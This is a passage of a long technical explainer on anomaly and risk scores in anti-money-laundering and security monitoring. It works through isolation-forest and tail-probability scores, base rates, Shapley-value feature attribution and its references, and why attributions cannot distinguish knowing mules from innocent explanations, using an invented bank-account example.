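# Explaining anomaly and risk scores: feature attribution and causal explanation

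## What anomaly and risk scores say, and three questions they leave open

Banks, security centres and factories use automated systems to monitor more activity than their staff could review. These systems score each payment, account, login or sensor reading. An anomaly score measures how unusual a case looks, while a risk score estimates how likely it is to lead to an outcome the organisation wants to catch. Cases that score above a threshold go to a human analyst, who has to work out what explains the score and whether to act.

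A score alone gives the analyst little information, so many systems supply an explanation with it. The usual kind is a feature attribution, which divides the score among the system's inputs, or features, such as the money an account received this week. It shows how much each feature raised or lowered the score relative to a reference, the case or population used for comparison. A causal explanation instead uses a model of how the inputs come about to look for the point where this case departed from normal. An analyst who mistakes one kind of explanation for the other can easily draw the wrong conclusion, and other people bear the consequences. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Anti-money laundering checks serious consequences for citizens unknown benefits* (2026) reports that former politicians and religious institutions in the Netherlands said these checks had in some cases left them unable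 to open an account or send money abroad.

### Anomaly scores

An anomaly score measures how unusual a case is compared with normal data. Developers can usually build one from a large set of mostly ordinary cases, without any examples of wrongdoing. The most direct approach estimates the probability distribution of ordinary cases and gives a high score to any case that is improbable under it, so the score measures rarity. Another approach uses an autoencoder, a type of neural network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then rebuilds the case from them. After training on ordinary cases, it rebuilds them well and strange ones badly, so the size of the mismatch, called the reconstruction error, serves as the score.

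An isolation forest works by chopping. As *RIFT* (2026) sets out the standard algorithm, the program takes a random sample of cases, picks one feature at random, picks a cut point at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature, and splits the sample there. It repeats this on each side until every case sits alone or the tree of cuts reaches a maximum depth. A case far from the others tends to end up alone after very few cuts. The program grows many such trees and averages the number of cuts per case, E(h). *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) gives the usual formula:

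score = 2^(−E(h)/c(n)), with c(n) = 2(ln(n − 1) + 0.5772) − 2(n − 1)/n

The term c(n) corrects for the sample size n. For samples of 256 cases, c(n) is about 10.2, so a case that needs an average of 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and a case that needs an average of only 4 scores 0.76. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly, and scores well below 0.5 indicate an ordinary case.

An isolation-forest score of 0.76 and a reconstruction error of 12 have no common unit, and nobody could tell from the two numbers which is the more alarming. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, put such scores on one scale by asking how often normal cases score as high:

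S(x) = −log P(f(X) ≥ f(x))

Here x is the case being scored, X is a case drawn at random from normal data, and f is any function that ranks cases from ordinary to strange, such as the isolation forest's output. The probability is the share of normal cases at least as strange as x, and the minus sign and natural logarithm turn small shares into large scores. S is 6.9 if one normal case in a thousand is at least as strange as x, and 13.8 if one in a million is. S depends only on the ranking, so two detectors that rank all cases the same way give the same S.

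The more familiar z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations, lacks this property. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a variable that is exactly the cube of another. An extreme value of one always coincides with an equally rare value of the other, but as the values become more extreme, the z-score of the cube grows without limit relative to the z-score of the original.

Tail probabilities also help people who monitor many measures at once avoid the easy mistake of simply adding the scores. Suppose two unrelated measures of an account each have S = 3, a level that about one normal account in twenty reaches. Adding them gives 6, which would mean one account in 400. But two measures can total 6 in many ways, so the correct combined score, S₁ + S₂ − log(1 + S₁ + S₂), is only 4.05, or about one account in 58. With dozens of measures and no such correction, nearly every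 customer's total looks unusual.

The score S depends on what counts as normal. For example, a deposit of 9,000 pounds is rare among shop workers but unremarkable among car dealers. Far out in the tail, S is also estimated from only a handful of past cases. Because S describes only normal accounts, the probability that something is wrong with a given account also depends on how common abnormal accounts are. If one normal account in a thousand looks as strange as this one, that does not make the probability 99.9%.

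### Risk scores and their labels

A risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely a recorded outcome is. Developers train a model on past cases labelled with the outcome, then use it to score new ones. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk score that the Singapore bank OCBC uses to find money mules, people whose accounts take in the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. The bank computes 280 features for each customer and combines them with LightGBM, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

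Training on good labels, where they exist, improves detection. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares anomaly and risk scores on SAML-D, a synthetic set of transactions in which all the laundering is known. At a limit of about one alert per 10,000 transactions, the risk models beat every anomaly detector. The autoencoder did best among the anomaly detectors, and the isolation forest was uninformative. Many unusual transactions are not laundering, and a detector trained without labelled examples cannot separate them from those that are.

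Real labels are much less clear than synthetic ones. OCBC counts a customer as a mule if the police have issued a seizure order or one of the bank's financial-crime investigators has reviewed and confirmed the case. A seizure order means the police suspect that the money is proceeds of crime, so a customer whom a fraudster tricked into forwarding it can get the same label as one who rented out the account for a fee. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that police filings may come late, that analysts may disagree on borderline cases, and that the customers labelled as non-mules include mules nobody caught. The model's inputs also include the number of police orders a customer has already received, so a high score may partly reflect an old suspicion.

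A risk score predicts a label, such as a seizure order, a report filed with the authorities, or a case that an investigator marked as substantiated. None of these labels is a finding of guilt, and better calibration does not change that. OCBC's team adjusted its scores so that roughly 80% of reviewed customers with a score of 0.8 should turn out to be confirmed mules. This adjustment makes the score a better forecast of confirmation but adds no information about what the customer knew or intended.

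Whatever shaped the labels will also shape the scores. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that 61.8% of the bank reports it examined concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, far more than their share of the population. It could not explain the figure. One possible explanation is discrimination; another is that labour migrants are more often victims of exploitation, which leaves traces in their accounts. In either case, a model trained to predict which transactions banks report could reproduce the pattern.

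### An invented case and three questions

The following case is invented, figures included. A part-time shop worker's bank account usually receives 300 pounds a week. One week it opens with a balance of 600 pounds and receives 9,000. Within a day, 8,100 pounds go out to a payee that the account has never paid before. The bank's monitoring system flags the account. Four explanations are open:

- The account holder is a knowing money mule, who forwards stolen money and keeps 900 pounds as a fee.
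- The account holder is a deceived mule, who believes, say, that forwarding payments is part of a new job.
- The payments belong to a lawful one-off event: the account holder sold one car and bought another.
- The bank's data contain a recording error and misstate what happened.

Only the first of these is a culpable explanation, meaning one in which the flagged person knowingly did something wrong. The others are innocent explanations of that person's part, even in the case of the deceived mule, where someone else committed a crime.

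An analyst with this account on the screen has three things to find out, and it pays to keep them apart:

1. Why did the model give this score?
2. Why did the inputs have these values?
3. Is anyone to blame?

Feature attribution explains the model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction among the inputs. For the invented account, it would presumably assign much of the credit to the 9,000 pounds and to how quickly most of the money left. That attribution could be correct and the analyst could still have no idea where the 9,000 pounds came from.

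Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) make the same distinction in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*. Attribution methods explain an anomaly score with respect to a trained model, whereas root cause analysis looks for the variables that caused the deviation in the process behind the data. The sale of a car, a fraudster's instruction and a mistyped amount are all causal answers of this kind.

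Blame also depends on what the account holder knew, which a payment record does not include. A knowing mule and a deceived mule could have received the same money from the same criminals and sent it to the same payee within the same hour.

### Observing and intervening

Why the inputs had these values is a causal question, and discussing causes requires some vocabulary beyond probability. For example, the fuel level in a car's tank moves the gauge's needle and also determines how far the car will go. A causal graph is a diagram of such relations, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The graph for this example has two arrows, one from fuel level to needle position and one from fuel level to distance.

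A driver who sees the fuel needle at empty is making an observation, and has good reason to expect the car to stop soon. If a passenger opens the dashboard and pushes the needle to empty with a finger, the car will go exactly as far as it would have gone anyway. The passenger has made an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside, and the needle's position no longer indicates how much fuel is in the tank. In every record of ordinary driving, a low needle and a short remaining distance go together. However many such records we have, they cannot show that moving the needle has no effect on the distance unless we also assume something about which variables cause which.

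If the tank holds 20 litres, we should expect the same needle reading whether we found it at that level or filled it to that level, because the tank level is the needle's only direct cause. Janzing and colleagues point out that, in a causal graph, the probability of a variable given the values of its direct causes is the same as its probability when somebody sets those causes to the same values.

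They add that even this leaves no straightforward answer to the question why a particular extreme value occurred. For that they turn to a structural causal model, a causal graph with an equation for each variable:

Xⱼ = fⱼ(PAⱼ, Nⱼ)

PAⱼ stands for the direct causes of Xⱼ (its "parents" in the graph), and Nⱼ for noise specific to Xⱼ and independent of the other variables' noise. For the gauge, the equation might be needle = tank level + noise. If the needle shows 5 litres when the tank holds 8, because the car is parked on a slope, the noise is −3. Had the tank held 20 litres, the needle on the same slope would have shown 17. Average readings over many cars would not give this result for one particular car, and an analyst explaining one odd account also needs an answer for a single case. The next step in tracing an anomaly is to measure how surprising each value is given its direct causes,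 using a conditional outlier score.

The difference between observing and intervening also applies to bank data. Mules tend to move money on quickly, so speed is useful for prediction. If a bank starts holding every outgoing payment for two days, same-day forwarding stops, but the mules who opened accounts last month are still mules. According to Sarpong and Commey, most feature attributions compute associations relative to a chosen reference. They become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

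### How many flagged accounts are mules

Before looking at the invented account in any detail, the analyst can ask how often a flag from this system is right. The answer turns on the base rate, the share of a population in which the condition sought is present. Let the invented bank have 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to mules, a base rate of 0.1%. The system flags 800 of the mules, or 80%. It also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 accounts, or 1%. Both rates sound respectable. Together they produce 10,790 flagged accounts, and mules make up 800 ÷ 10,790 of them, which is 7.4%. The invented bank's flagged accounts divide as follows:

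| Explanation | Flagged accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing mule | 400 | 3.7% |
| Deceived mule | 400 | 3.7% |
| Lawful event | 9,490 | 88.0% |
| Recording error | 500 | 4.6% |

The flag raises the chance that the account belongs to a mule from 0.1% to 7.4%, a 74-fold increase. But given only the flag, the chance of a culpable explanation is still below 4%, and a recording error is more likely than a knowing mule. Further evidence will change these probabilities by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another.

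Precision, the share of flags that are right, changes with the base rate even if the detector stays the same, so claims about it can mislead badly. With 10,000 mules among the million accounts, catching 80% of mules and flagging 1% of other accounts would give 8,000 mules among 17,900 flags, or 45% precision. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports a model with 50% precision on a synthetic benchmark in which 20% of accounts are suspicious. The model catches 60% of suspicious accounts and flags 15% of benign ones. The paper warns that precision would fall at the much lower base rates of real data. At a base rate of 0.1%, about one in 250 of the model's flags would be right.

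It also cites industry estimates that over 95% of alerts in money-laundering and trade monitoring are false positives. Official counts are harder to find and measure something slightly different. Dutch law requires banks, payment firms and others to report unusual transactions to FIU-the Netherlands, the country's financial intelligence unit. Its analysts declare some of them suspicious and pass those on to investigators. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) records over 3 million reports received in 2025 and 92,043 transactions declared suspicious, about 3 for every 100 reports.

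Some 60% of those 3 million reports were filed because a transaction crossed a fixed threshold, such as a credit card payment above 15,000 euros, and not because anyone suspected it. The remaining 40%, or about 1.2 million, were based on a reporter's own suspicion. They led to roughly 80,000 of the suspicious transactions, a yield closer to 7 in 100.

"Suspicious" is also an administrative label. Just over half of the 92,043 transactions received it because they matched people whom investigators already had on file as suspects. FIU-the Netherlands also attributes part of the fall in its own case files to the departure of experienced investigators, so the number of suspicious transactions in a year depends partly on how many experienced investigators the unit has. No one has cleared the other 97% either. The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that the unit's investigations do not show how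 many reports relate to money laundering.

Yang, Chen and colleagues give a finer breakdown for computer security in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, which examines 115 million network alerts that an American supercomputing centre logged between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks, and at least 27% to failed attempts. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule correctly matched the event it was written for, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the event. A typical example is an old version of Java that a legacy system still needs. The percentages come from one unusually open research network, and they are shares of alerts rather than incidents. A single intruder's login attempts set off 1,069 alerts.

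Yields can be far higher when analysts see only the very top of the ranking. At OCBC, analysts confirmed 61% of the alerts from the bank's old rules and 89% of those from the new model, which scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week for a team that can investigate about 100. The 89% may be somewhat too high, because it comes from one bank over a short period and the analysts could see the model's explanation when they judged each alert. A strict threshold also misses more cases. Zhang and colleagues report that about one in five known mules scored below the threshold in OCBC's tests. The LightGBM model in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* was even stricter. It was right in 64 of its 72 alerts but missed 1,633 laundering transactions.

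## Computing a feature attribution for a score

The invented account is now on an analyst's screen with a score of 95 out of 100. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the bank's model uses only two inputs, each of which is either true or false of a given week:

- **A:** the inflow was at least ten times the usual.
- **B:** most of the inflow went out again within a day.

In this example, also with invented figures, the model gives a score of 5 when neither A nor B holds, 25 when only A holds, 15 when only B holds and 95 when both hold. An ordinary week for this account scores 5, which leaves 90 of the 95 points to divide between A and B.

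### The Shapley value by hand

To attribute a score to its inputs, we can start from the ordinary week, add the inputs one at a time and note how much each one raises the score. Each rise depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all the orders. Game theorists devised this value to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. If A comes first, it raises the score from 5 to 25, a rise of 20. If B is already there, A raises the score from 15 to 95, a rise of 80. A therefore gets (20 + 80) ÷ 2 = 50. B adds 10 when it comes first and 70 when it comes second, so it gets 40.

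For any number of inputs n, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value function v(S) gives the score when only the inputs in S are present. The second bracket is therefore how much the score changes when input i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, both shares are one half.

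*On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) lists three of the properties that make this formula appealing. The attributions add up to the whole difference (here 50 + 40 = 95 − 5), two inputs that contribute equally get equal amounts, and an input that contributes nothing gets zero.

The attribution does not show how A and B interact. Alone, A adds 20 points and B adds 10. The other 60 points appear only when A and B occur together, and the formula splits them equally. A model in which A always added 50 and B always added 40 would produce the same attribution for this account, but it would give a score of 55 to a customer who received a lump sum and kept it, while the bank's model gives 25.

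For an arbitrary model with many inputs, the sum has too many terms to calculate one by one. The 280 features in OCBC's mule model, for instance, have about 2 × 10⁸⁴ possible combinations. SHAP, the best-known family of methods for applying Shapley values to models, includes an approximation called Kernel SHAP. It scores a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Takeishi and Kawahara follow a common recommendation for the sample size, 2,048 plus twice the number of inputs, which would be 2,608 combinations for 280 features.

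### Choosing the reference

The 50 and the 40 explain how this week differs from an ordinary one. The analyst could instead compare the account with customers who also received a lump sum that week but left it where it was. Those customers score 25. Swapping the account's inflow for theirs makes no difference, because A holds for them as well:

| Inputs taken from the flagged account | Reference: an ordinary week | Reference: lump-sum customers |
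|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 25 |
| A only | 25 | 25 |
| B only | 15 | 95 |
| A and B | 95 | 95 |
| **Attribution to A** | **50** | **0** |
| **Attribution to B** | **40** | **70** |

Both attributions are correct, but they explain the score relative to different references. With the ordinary week as reference, the analyst learns that the system flagged the account this week and not last week because far more money came in than usual and left quickly. With the lump-sum customers as reference, the analyst learns why the system singled out this account among those with a windfall. The inflow's attribution is then 0, which leaves the outgoing payment to investigate. An analyst who saw only this second attribution might conclude that the inflow had no effect on the score, but without it the account would have scored 15.

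In practice the reference is often whatever the software uses by default. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey list the common choices as a row of zeros, the population mean, or random draws from the training data. In bank data, a row of zeros might describe a customer aged zero with no income. If only some customers have a mortgage, the population mean describes a customer with part of a mortgage. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes an attribution should publish the assumptions with it.

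### What "absent" means

To compute v(S), the software needs a score for a case in which some inputs are missing, and most models cannot produce a score with a gap in the data. Something has to fill it. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three value functions:

- The **single-reference** version fills the gap with the values of one chosen reference case.
- The **marginal** version does the same with many reference cases in turn and averages the scores.
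- The **conditional** version averages the scores of cases that share the flagged case's values for the inputs in S, or in symbols v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The marginal and conditional versions can differ a lot when inputs are correlated. A simpler invented model gives 25 when A holds and 5 otherwise. It does not use input C, a marker in the bank's records that another system sets in exactly the weeks when A holds. If A holds in one week in ten, the average score is 7, leaving 18 points to explain in a week with a large inflow.

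In the marginal version, filling in C while drawing A at random from other weeks leaves the average score at 7. C adds nothing in either order, so A gets all 18 points. In the conditional version, the weeks that share this week's value of C are exactly the weeks in which A holds, and their average score is 25. Whichever input comes first therefore adds 18 and the other adds nothing, so A and C get 9 each, even though the model ignores C. Takeishi and Kawahara explain that, in general, conditional attributions depend on the distribution of the data as well as on the model, so an input that contributes nothing is no longer guaranteed an attribution of zero.

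The marginal version also has a fault, which is that it can score combinations of values that could never occur. Suppose the bank's model used amounts in pounds. The marginal version would then score weeks that combine this account's outflow of 8,100 pounds with an inflow of 300 and an opening balance of 600. An account without an overdraft cannot have such a week, so the training data would contain nothing like it, and the model's score for it could be almost anything.

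An auditor who wants to know which inputs a model uses should therefore prefer the marginal version and watch for impossible combinations. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know which inputs carry information about the score, but it is hard to compute for an anomaly because few or no past cases share the anomaly's unusual values.

### References that adapt to the case

Some methods made for anomaly scores let the case itself determine what should fill the gap. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, compare an anomaly with similar normal states. They work with industrial sensors, where the case is a window of readings over a short period. For each sensor, the method goes through these steps:

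1. Set that sensor aside and find the K normal windows in which the other sensors behaved most as they did in the flagged window.
2. Replace the sensor's readings with those from each of the K windows in turn, leaving the other sensors as they were.
3. Average the resulting falls in the anomaly score.

Distances between windows become unreliable when there are many sensors, so the method searches in a compressed representation of the windows. Mishra and colleagues also prove that this conditional attribution differs from the marginal one by at most the detector's sensitivity to the sensor multiplied by the distance between the distribution of the sensor's readings in this context and the distribution of its readings overall. If the sensor is independent of the rest, that distance is zero and the two attributions agree.

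They report identifying the faulty sensors better than existing methods on two benchmarks, one of them from a water-treatment plant with 51 sensors. But the formula replaces one sensor at a time and does not average over orders, so the attributions can add up to more than the amount being explained. In the invented figures for the flagged account, removing A alone lowers the score by 80 and removing B alone lowers it by 70, for a total of 150 when there were only 90 points to explain. Duplicate inputs cause a worse problem. If C always equals A, the normal weeks that match on C also match on A, so replacing A changes nothing and both inputs get zero. A fault that shows up in two redundant sensors could be missing from the explanation for the same reason.

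Takeishi and Kawahara keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. They treat an input as absent by giving it whatever value makes the case look most normal:

v(S) = the lowest anomaly score obtainable near the case while the inputs in S keep their values

In the version with amounts in pounds, this method would hold the outflow at 8,100 and search for an inflow that goes with it, perhaps several thousand pounds, whereas a fixed reference would insert 300. For the two-input account, if the search extends as far as an ordinary week, it finds the scores 5, 25, 15 and 95, so the attributions are again 50 and 40.

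Searching separately for every combination of fixed inputs would take too long, so the program runs one search with every input free and one more for each input held fixed. Each search looks for a nearby minimum, with a penalty for moving far from the original case. For larger sets of fixed inputs, the program averages the solutions from these searches. The paper gives a practical range of about 100 to 500 inputs.

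To test the method, Takeishi and Kawahara took normal cases from six public datasets, altered one input in each, and checked how highly the method ranked that input. Their measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the altered input always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With one common density-based detector, the new method scored 0.90 on thyroid data, against 0.51 for Kernel SHAP with fixed references. On a chemical dataset with 166 inputs, it scored 0.95 against 0.25. On network intrusions it scored 0.56, while ranking each input by its own rarity scored 0.87. With another detector, on heart data with 274 inputs, the new method scored 0.04. It did better than the other Shapley methods in most settings, but an analyst can't know in advance whether it will do badly on a particular case. Altering one input at random also favours methods that consider inputs one at a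 time, whereas the changes that matter in a bank account tend to affect several inputs at once.

### Explaining a reconstruction error

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is a sum of squared differences, one for each input, so the inputs can be ranked by error. Takeishi and Kawahara warn against relying on this ranking alone to explain a score, because an input with a normal value can have a large error when another input that usually moves with it is abnormal.

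Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, add an explanation of why the autoencoder rebuilt those inputs badly:

1. Rank the inputs by reconstruction error and keep those that make up most of the total, for instance 80%.
2. For each one, take its rebuilt value as the output to explain, and use Kernel SHAP to divide that value among the other inputs.
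3. Compare the rebuilt value with the true one. Inputs that pushed it away from the truth contribute to the anomaly, and inputs that pushed it towards the truth offset the anomaly.

Antwarg and colleagues give the example of a large painkiller prescription for a 30-year-old man with no other illnesses. The amount is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the autoencoder rebuilds it as 0.01. The man's age, his clean medical history and a previous prescription five days earlier all lowered the rebuilt amount, so they contribute to the anomaly. A recent car accident raised it. The researchers suggest that the accident may make the prescription correct. An offsetting input can therefore point the analyst to a possible innocent explanation that a list of the largest errors would have left out. It doesn't confirm that explanation, because the accident raises the rebuilt amount whether or not this man needed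 the pills.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data in which one input was always the sum of two others, using autoencoders whose weights they set by hand. They broke this rule in 5,000 cases and compared the explanations with the known answer. All but seven explanations were complete, and those seven became complete when the researchers enlarged the set of background cases that Kernel SHAP uses as its reference. On real credit card data, replacing the inputs that SHAP picked out with their average values reduced the mean anomaly score from 0.0252 to 0.0173, only slightly more than replacing randomly chosen inputs, which reduced it to 0.0181.

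### When the anomaly is a gap between prediction and observation

Many monitoring systems predict a quantity and raise an alarm when the observed value is far from the prediction. For example, a model f might predict a building's energy use y from an input x consisting of the weather and the time of day. The anomaly is the gap f(x) − y. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), Idé and Abe prove that the usual attribution methods are "deviation-agnostic", meaning that they ignore this gap.

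Shapley values attribute the gap f(x) − y to the inputs in x the same way they attribute the prediction f(x) alone. The observed y is the same whichever inputs are present, so it appears in both v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) and cancels when we subtract one from the other. Idé and Abe prove the same result for integrated gradients and LIME. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference to the case, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the slope. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around the case, and subtracting a constant shifts only the intercept.

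Suppose a model predicts the invented account's weekly outflow from its inflow and the time of the month. If it predicts 4,000 pounds and the bank observes 8,100, a Shapley attribution of the gap would explain why the prediction was 4,000 rather than, say, the average of 250. The attribution would be the same if the customer had sent 4,000 pounds, or nothing.

The result covers only attributions of the prediction and of the signed gap, where the observed value y is simply subtracted. If we attribute the squared gap instead, expanding (f(x) − y)² gives a term −2y f(x), so y no longer cancels. The proof also does not cover attributions of a reconstruction error or a density-based anomaly score.

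Idé and Abe's remedy is likelihood compensation, which looks for the correction to the inputs that would make the observed output look normal. For a single case, the correction δ is the one that minimises:

[y − f(x + δ)]² / 2σ² + ½λ‖δ‖₂² + ν‖δ‖₁

The first term is small when the model's prediction for the corrected inputs is close to the observed value, relative to σ², the usual spread of the model's errors. The second term keeps the correction small, and the third sets minor corrections to exactly zero, so the explanation includes only a few inputs. The program starts with almost no correction, queries the model at nearby points to estimate its slope, and changes δ to bring the prediction closer to the observed value. It repeats these steps until the two match or the slope is close to zero. It doesn't need access to the training data or the model's internals.

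In the simplest demonstration of likelihood compensation, two cases have identical inputs, but one observed value is too high and the other too low. The method corrects their inputs in opposite directions, while LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values cannot distinguish the two cases. In Boston house-price data, the most anomalous district had slightly too many rooms per home for its rather low prices, and likelihood compensation proposed reducing the number of rooms by about half a standard deviation. LIME gave the number of rooms a positive weight, because more rooms generally mean higher prices.

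Idé and Abe compared the older methods with likelihood compensation on the five strongest outliers in each of three datasets. On average, Shapley values picked out 67% to 80% of the same leading inputs, and the signs agreed for 65% to 86% of inputs. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knew the true explanation of these outliers. An analyst can probably use an ordinary attribution to decide which inputs to look at first, but should not rely on it to tell whether a value was too high or too low.

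Likelihood compensation also attributes the whole discrepancy to the inputs. Idé and Abe concede that if the recorded y is badly wrong, the attribution problem is ill-posed for any method.

### Revealing one input at a time

All of these methods can produce a long list of numbers, which an analyst with a queue of alerts may not finish reading. In *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues propose showing the inputs one at a time, in order of importance, until the analyst has seen enough to decide. A good explanation then lets the analyst recognise a true anomaly after seeing only a few inputs.

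Finding the best order is computationally intractable in general, so the methods use shortcuts. The main one, sequential marginal, starts with the input whose value is rarest on its own. It then adds the input that makes the pair rarest, then the one that makes the trio rarest, and so on. A faster variant ranks inputs by their individual rarity and ignores combinations. The dropout methods instead look for inputs whose removal makes the rest of the case look most normal.

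Testing this on people would have taken thousands of sessions, so Siddiqui and colleagues simulated the analyst. They trained classifiers on labelled data, one for each subset of inputs, and counted how many inputs a classifier needed before the probability that the case was normal fell to a threshold of 10%, 20% or 30%. The main experiment covered over 10,000 benchmarks built from seven public datasets. Every method beat random ordering. The marginal methods were significantly better than dropout on four of the seven datasets and never significantly worse.

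Taking account of combinations made almost no difference, probably because a single well-chosen input was enough for the simulated analyst on most of the datasets. When the researchers replaced the anomaly detector with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, the sequential method often did better than the one that needs less computation. These benchmarks are a poor guide to cases like the invented account, where 60 of the 90 points come from A and B together.

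The experiments also included only true anomalies. Siddiqui and colleagues say that revealing inputs in this way may not help an analyst clear a normal case any faster, and they leave explanations for false positives to future work. At the invented bank, 92.6% of flagged accounts do not belong to mules. For those accounts, the method would reveal the most suspicious-looking inputs first, and an analyst who stopped once the evidence seemed convincing might never see the input that pointed to a car sale.

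## What a feature attribution cannot tell the analyst

The attribution for the invented account assigns 50 points to the unusually large inflow (A) and 40 to the speed at which most of it left (B). Because of what goes into the calculation, this doesn't make any of the four explanations (knowing mule, deceived mule, lawful event or recording error) more likely.

### Four explanations, one attribution

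Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define an attribution method in its most general form as a function of three things:

attribution = Φ(model, reference, case)

The "case" is the row of inputs that the bank recorded for this account this week. The row is the same, with A and B true, whether the account holder is a knowing mule, was tricked by a fraudster, or sold one car and bought another. It is also the same if the bank posted another customer's payments to this account by mistake. The model and the reference do not depend on which explanation is right either, so the result is 50 and 40 in all four situations.

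Evidence that is equally probable under two explanations has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change their relative odds. If an analyst has already taken the inputs into account and knows how far to trust the score, reading the attribution should not change their confidence that they are dealing with a knowing mule.

Real mules and real car sellers would seldom produce identical rows. A model with 280 inputs, like OCBC's, might include the age of the account or the history of the payee, and those might differ. If they do, the differing inputs are the evidence, and the analyst can read them in the record. The attribution adds only how far each one moved the score. It may even draw the analyst's attention away from the input that matters most. Knowing and deceived mules can get the same label at OCBC, so an input that separates the two does little to help a model predict those labels. It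 would tend to get an attribution near zero, however much it revealed about blame.

*Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives an example from outside banking. Two identical videos appear on an online platform. If the second is an unauthorised copy of the first, all the credit for some outcome belongs to the maker of the first, even though an equal split may seem sensible. The content does not show who copied whom, so no calculation based on the content alone can assign the credit correctly.

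### What an attribution is still good for

Attributions can still help an analyst decide where to look first. For an analyst with 280 inputs and a queue of alerts, a list headed by the inflow and the outgoing payment is a sensible starting point. It leads the analyst to the payment records, which may contain a car dealer's invoice number. The evidence comes from those records, and the attribution shortens the search for it. Experiments are needed to determine how much attributions help analysts in practice.

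An attribution is more useful when it helps expose a bad score. Suppose 40 of another account's 90 points came from a field for foreign residence, and the analyst knows that a software update filled in that field wrongly last month. The analyst should then trust the score much less and move their estimate back towards the base rate of 0.1%. The attribution changes the odds here by showing that the score relied on that field, but only because the analyst already knew the field was wrong. The software treats a false value like a true one, so A still gets its 50 points even if the 9,000 pounds belong to another customer.

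### Causal, but about the model

Some researchers defend attribution as a causal explanation in its own right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate two things that usually go by the same name: the true features of a person or object, and the numbers that somebody plugs into the algorithm. Normally the true features determine the numbers, and the numbers determine the output. But anyone with access to the algorithm can overwrite a number and leave the person as they were. This is a genuine intervention. The average output after it is

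E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where "do" means setting the inputs in S from outside and the remaining inputs keep their usual distribution. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. To calculate it, we need only one piece of causal knowledge, that an algorithm's inputs cause its output.

The argument is sound but narrow. Janzing and colleagues say they are not discussing causal relations "in the real world outside the computer", where the predicted attribute may cause the features. In their tests on linear models, the marginal version came closer to the correct attribution than the conditional version did. But they defined the correct attribution as an input's coefficient times its distance from the mean, so these tests were also about the model.

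On the invented account, the two kinds of intervention give different scores. If the analyst overwrites A in the bank's model and leaves B alone, the score falls from 95 to 15. If the 9,000 pounds had never arrived, the account would have held about 900 pounds and could not have sent 8,100. The week would presumably have been ordinary, with a score of 5. The scores differ because the inflow made the outflow possible. In general, intervening on a model's inputs matches intervening in the world only if the causal graph is flat, with no arrows between the features (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026, *FADO*), which is true of few bank accounts.

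Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right attribution depends on its purpose. For a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, they recommend the marginal version, which is true to the model. They tested this on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site:

1. Train a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower will default.
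2. Rank each applicant's features by their Shapley values, once in the marginal version and once in the conditional version.
3. Set the top features to the population mean one at a time, up to ten of them, and record how far the predicted log odds of default fall.

Changing features according to the marginal ranking lowered the predicted odds much more than using the conditional ranking, which includes correlated features that the model hardly uses. Changing those features has little effect on the prediction. However, Chen and colleagues measured success by the model's output after changing values in a dataset, which did not make any borrower more likely to repay.

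The paper's other example aimed to learn about biology rather than explain a particular model. It used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a model that picks out only a few genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the marginal one. Being "true to the data" helped because a gene the model had left out could still get credit through its correlation with genes the model used. But that credit still reflects correlation. The ranking could not mistake an effect for a cause here because, in the simulation, genes influenced the response and never the reverse.

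### Five small causal patterns

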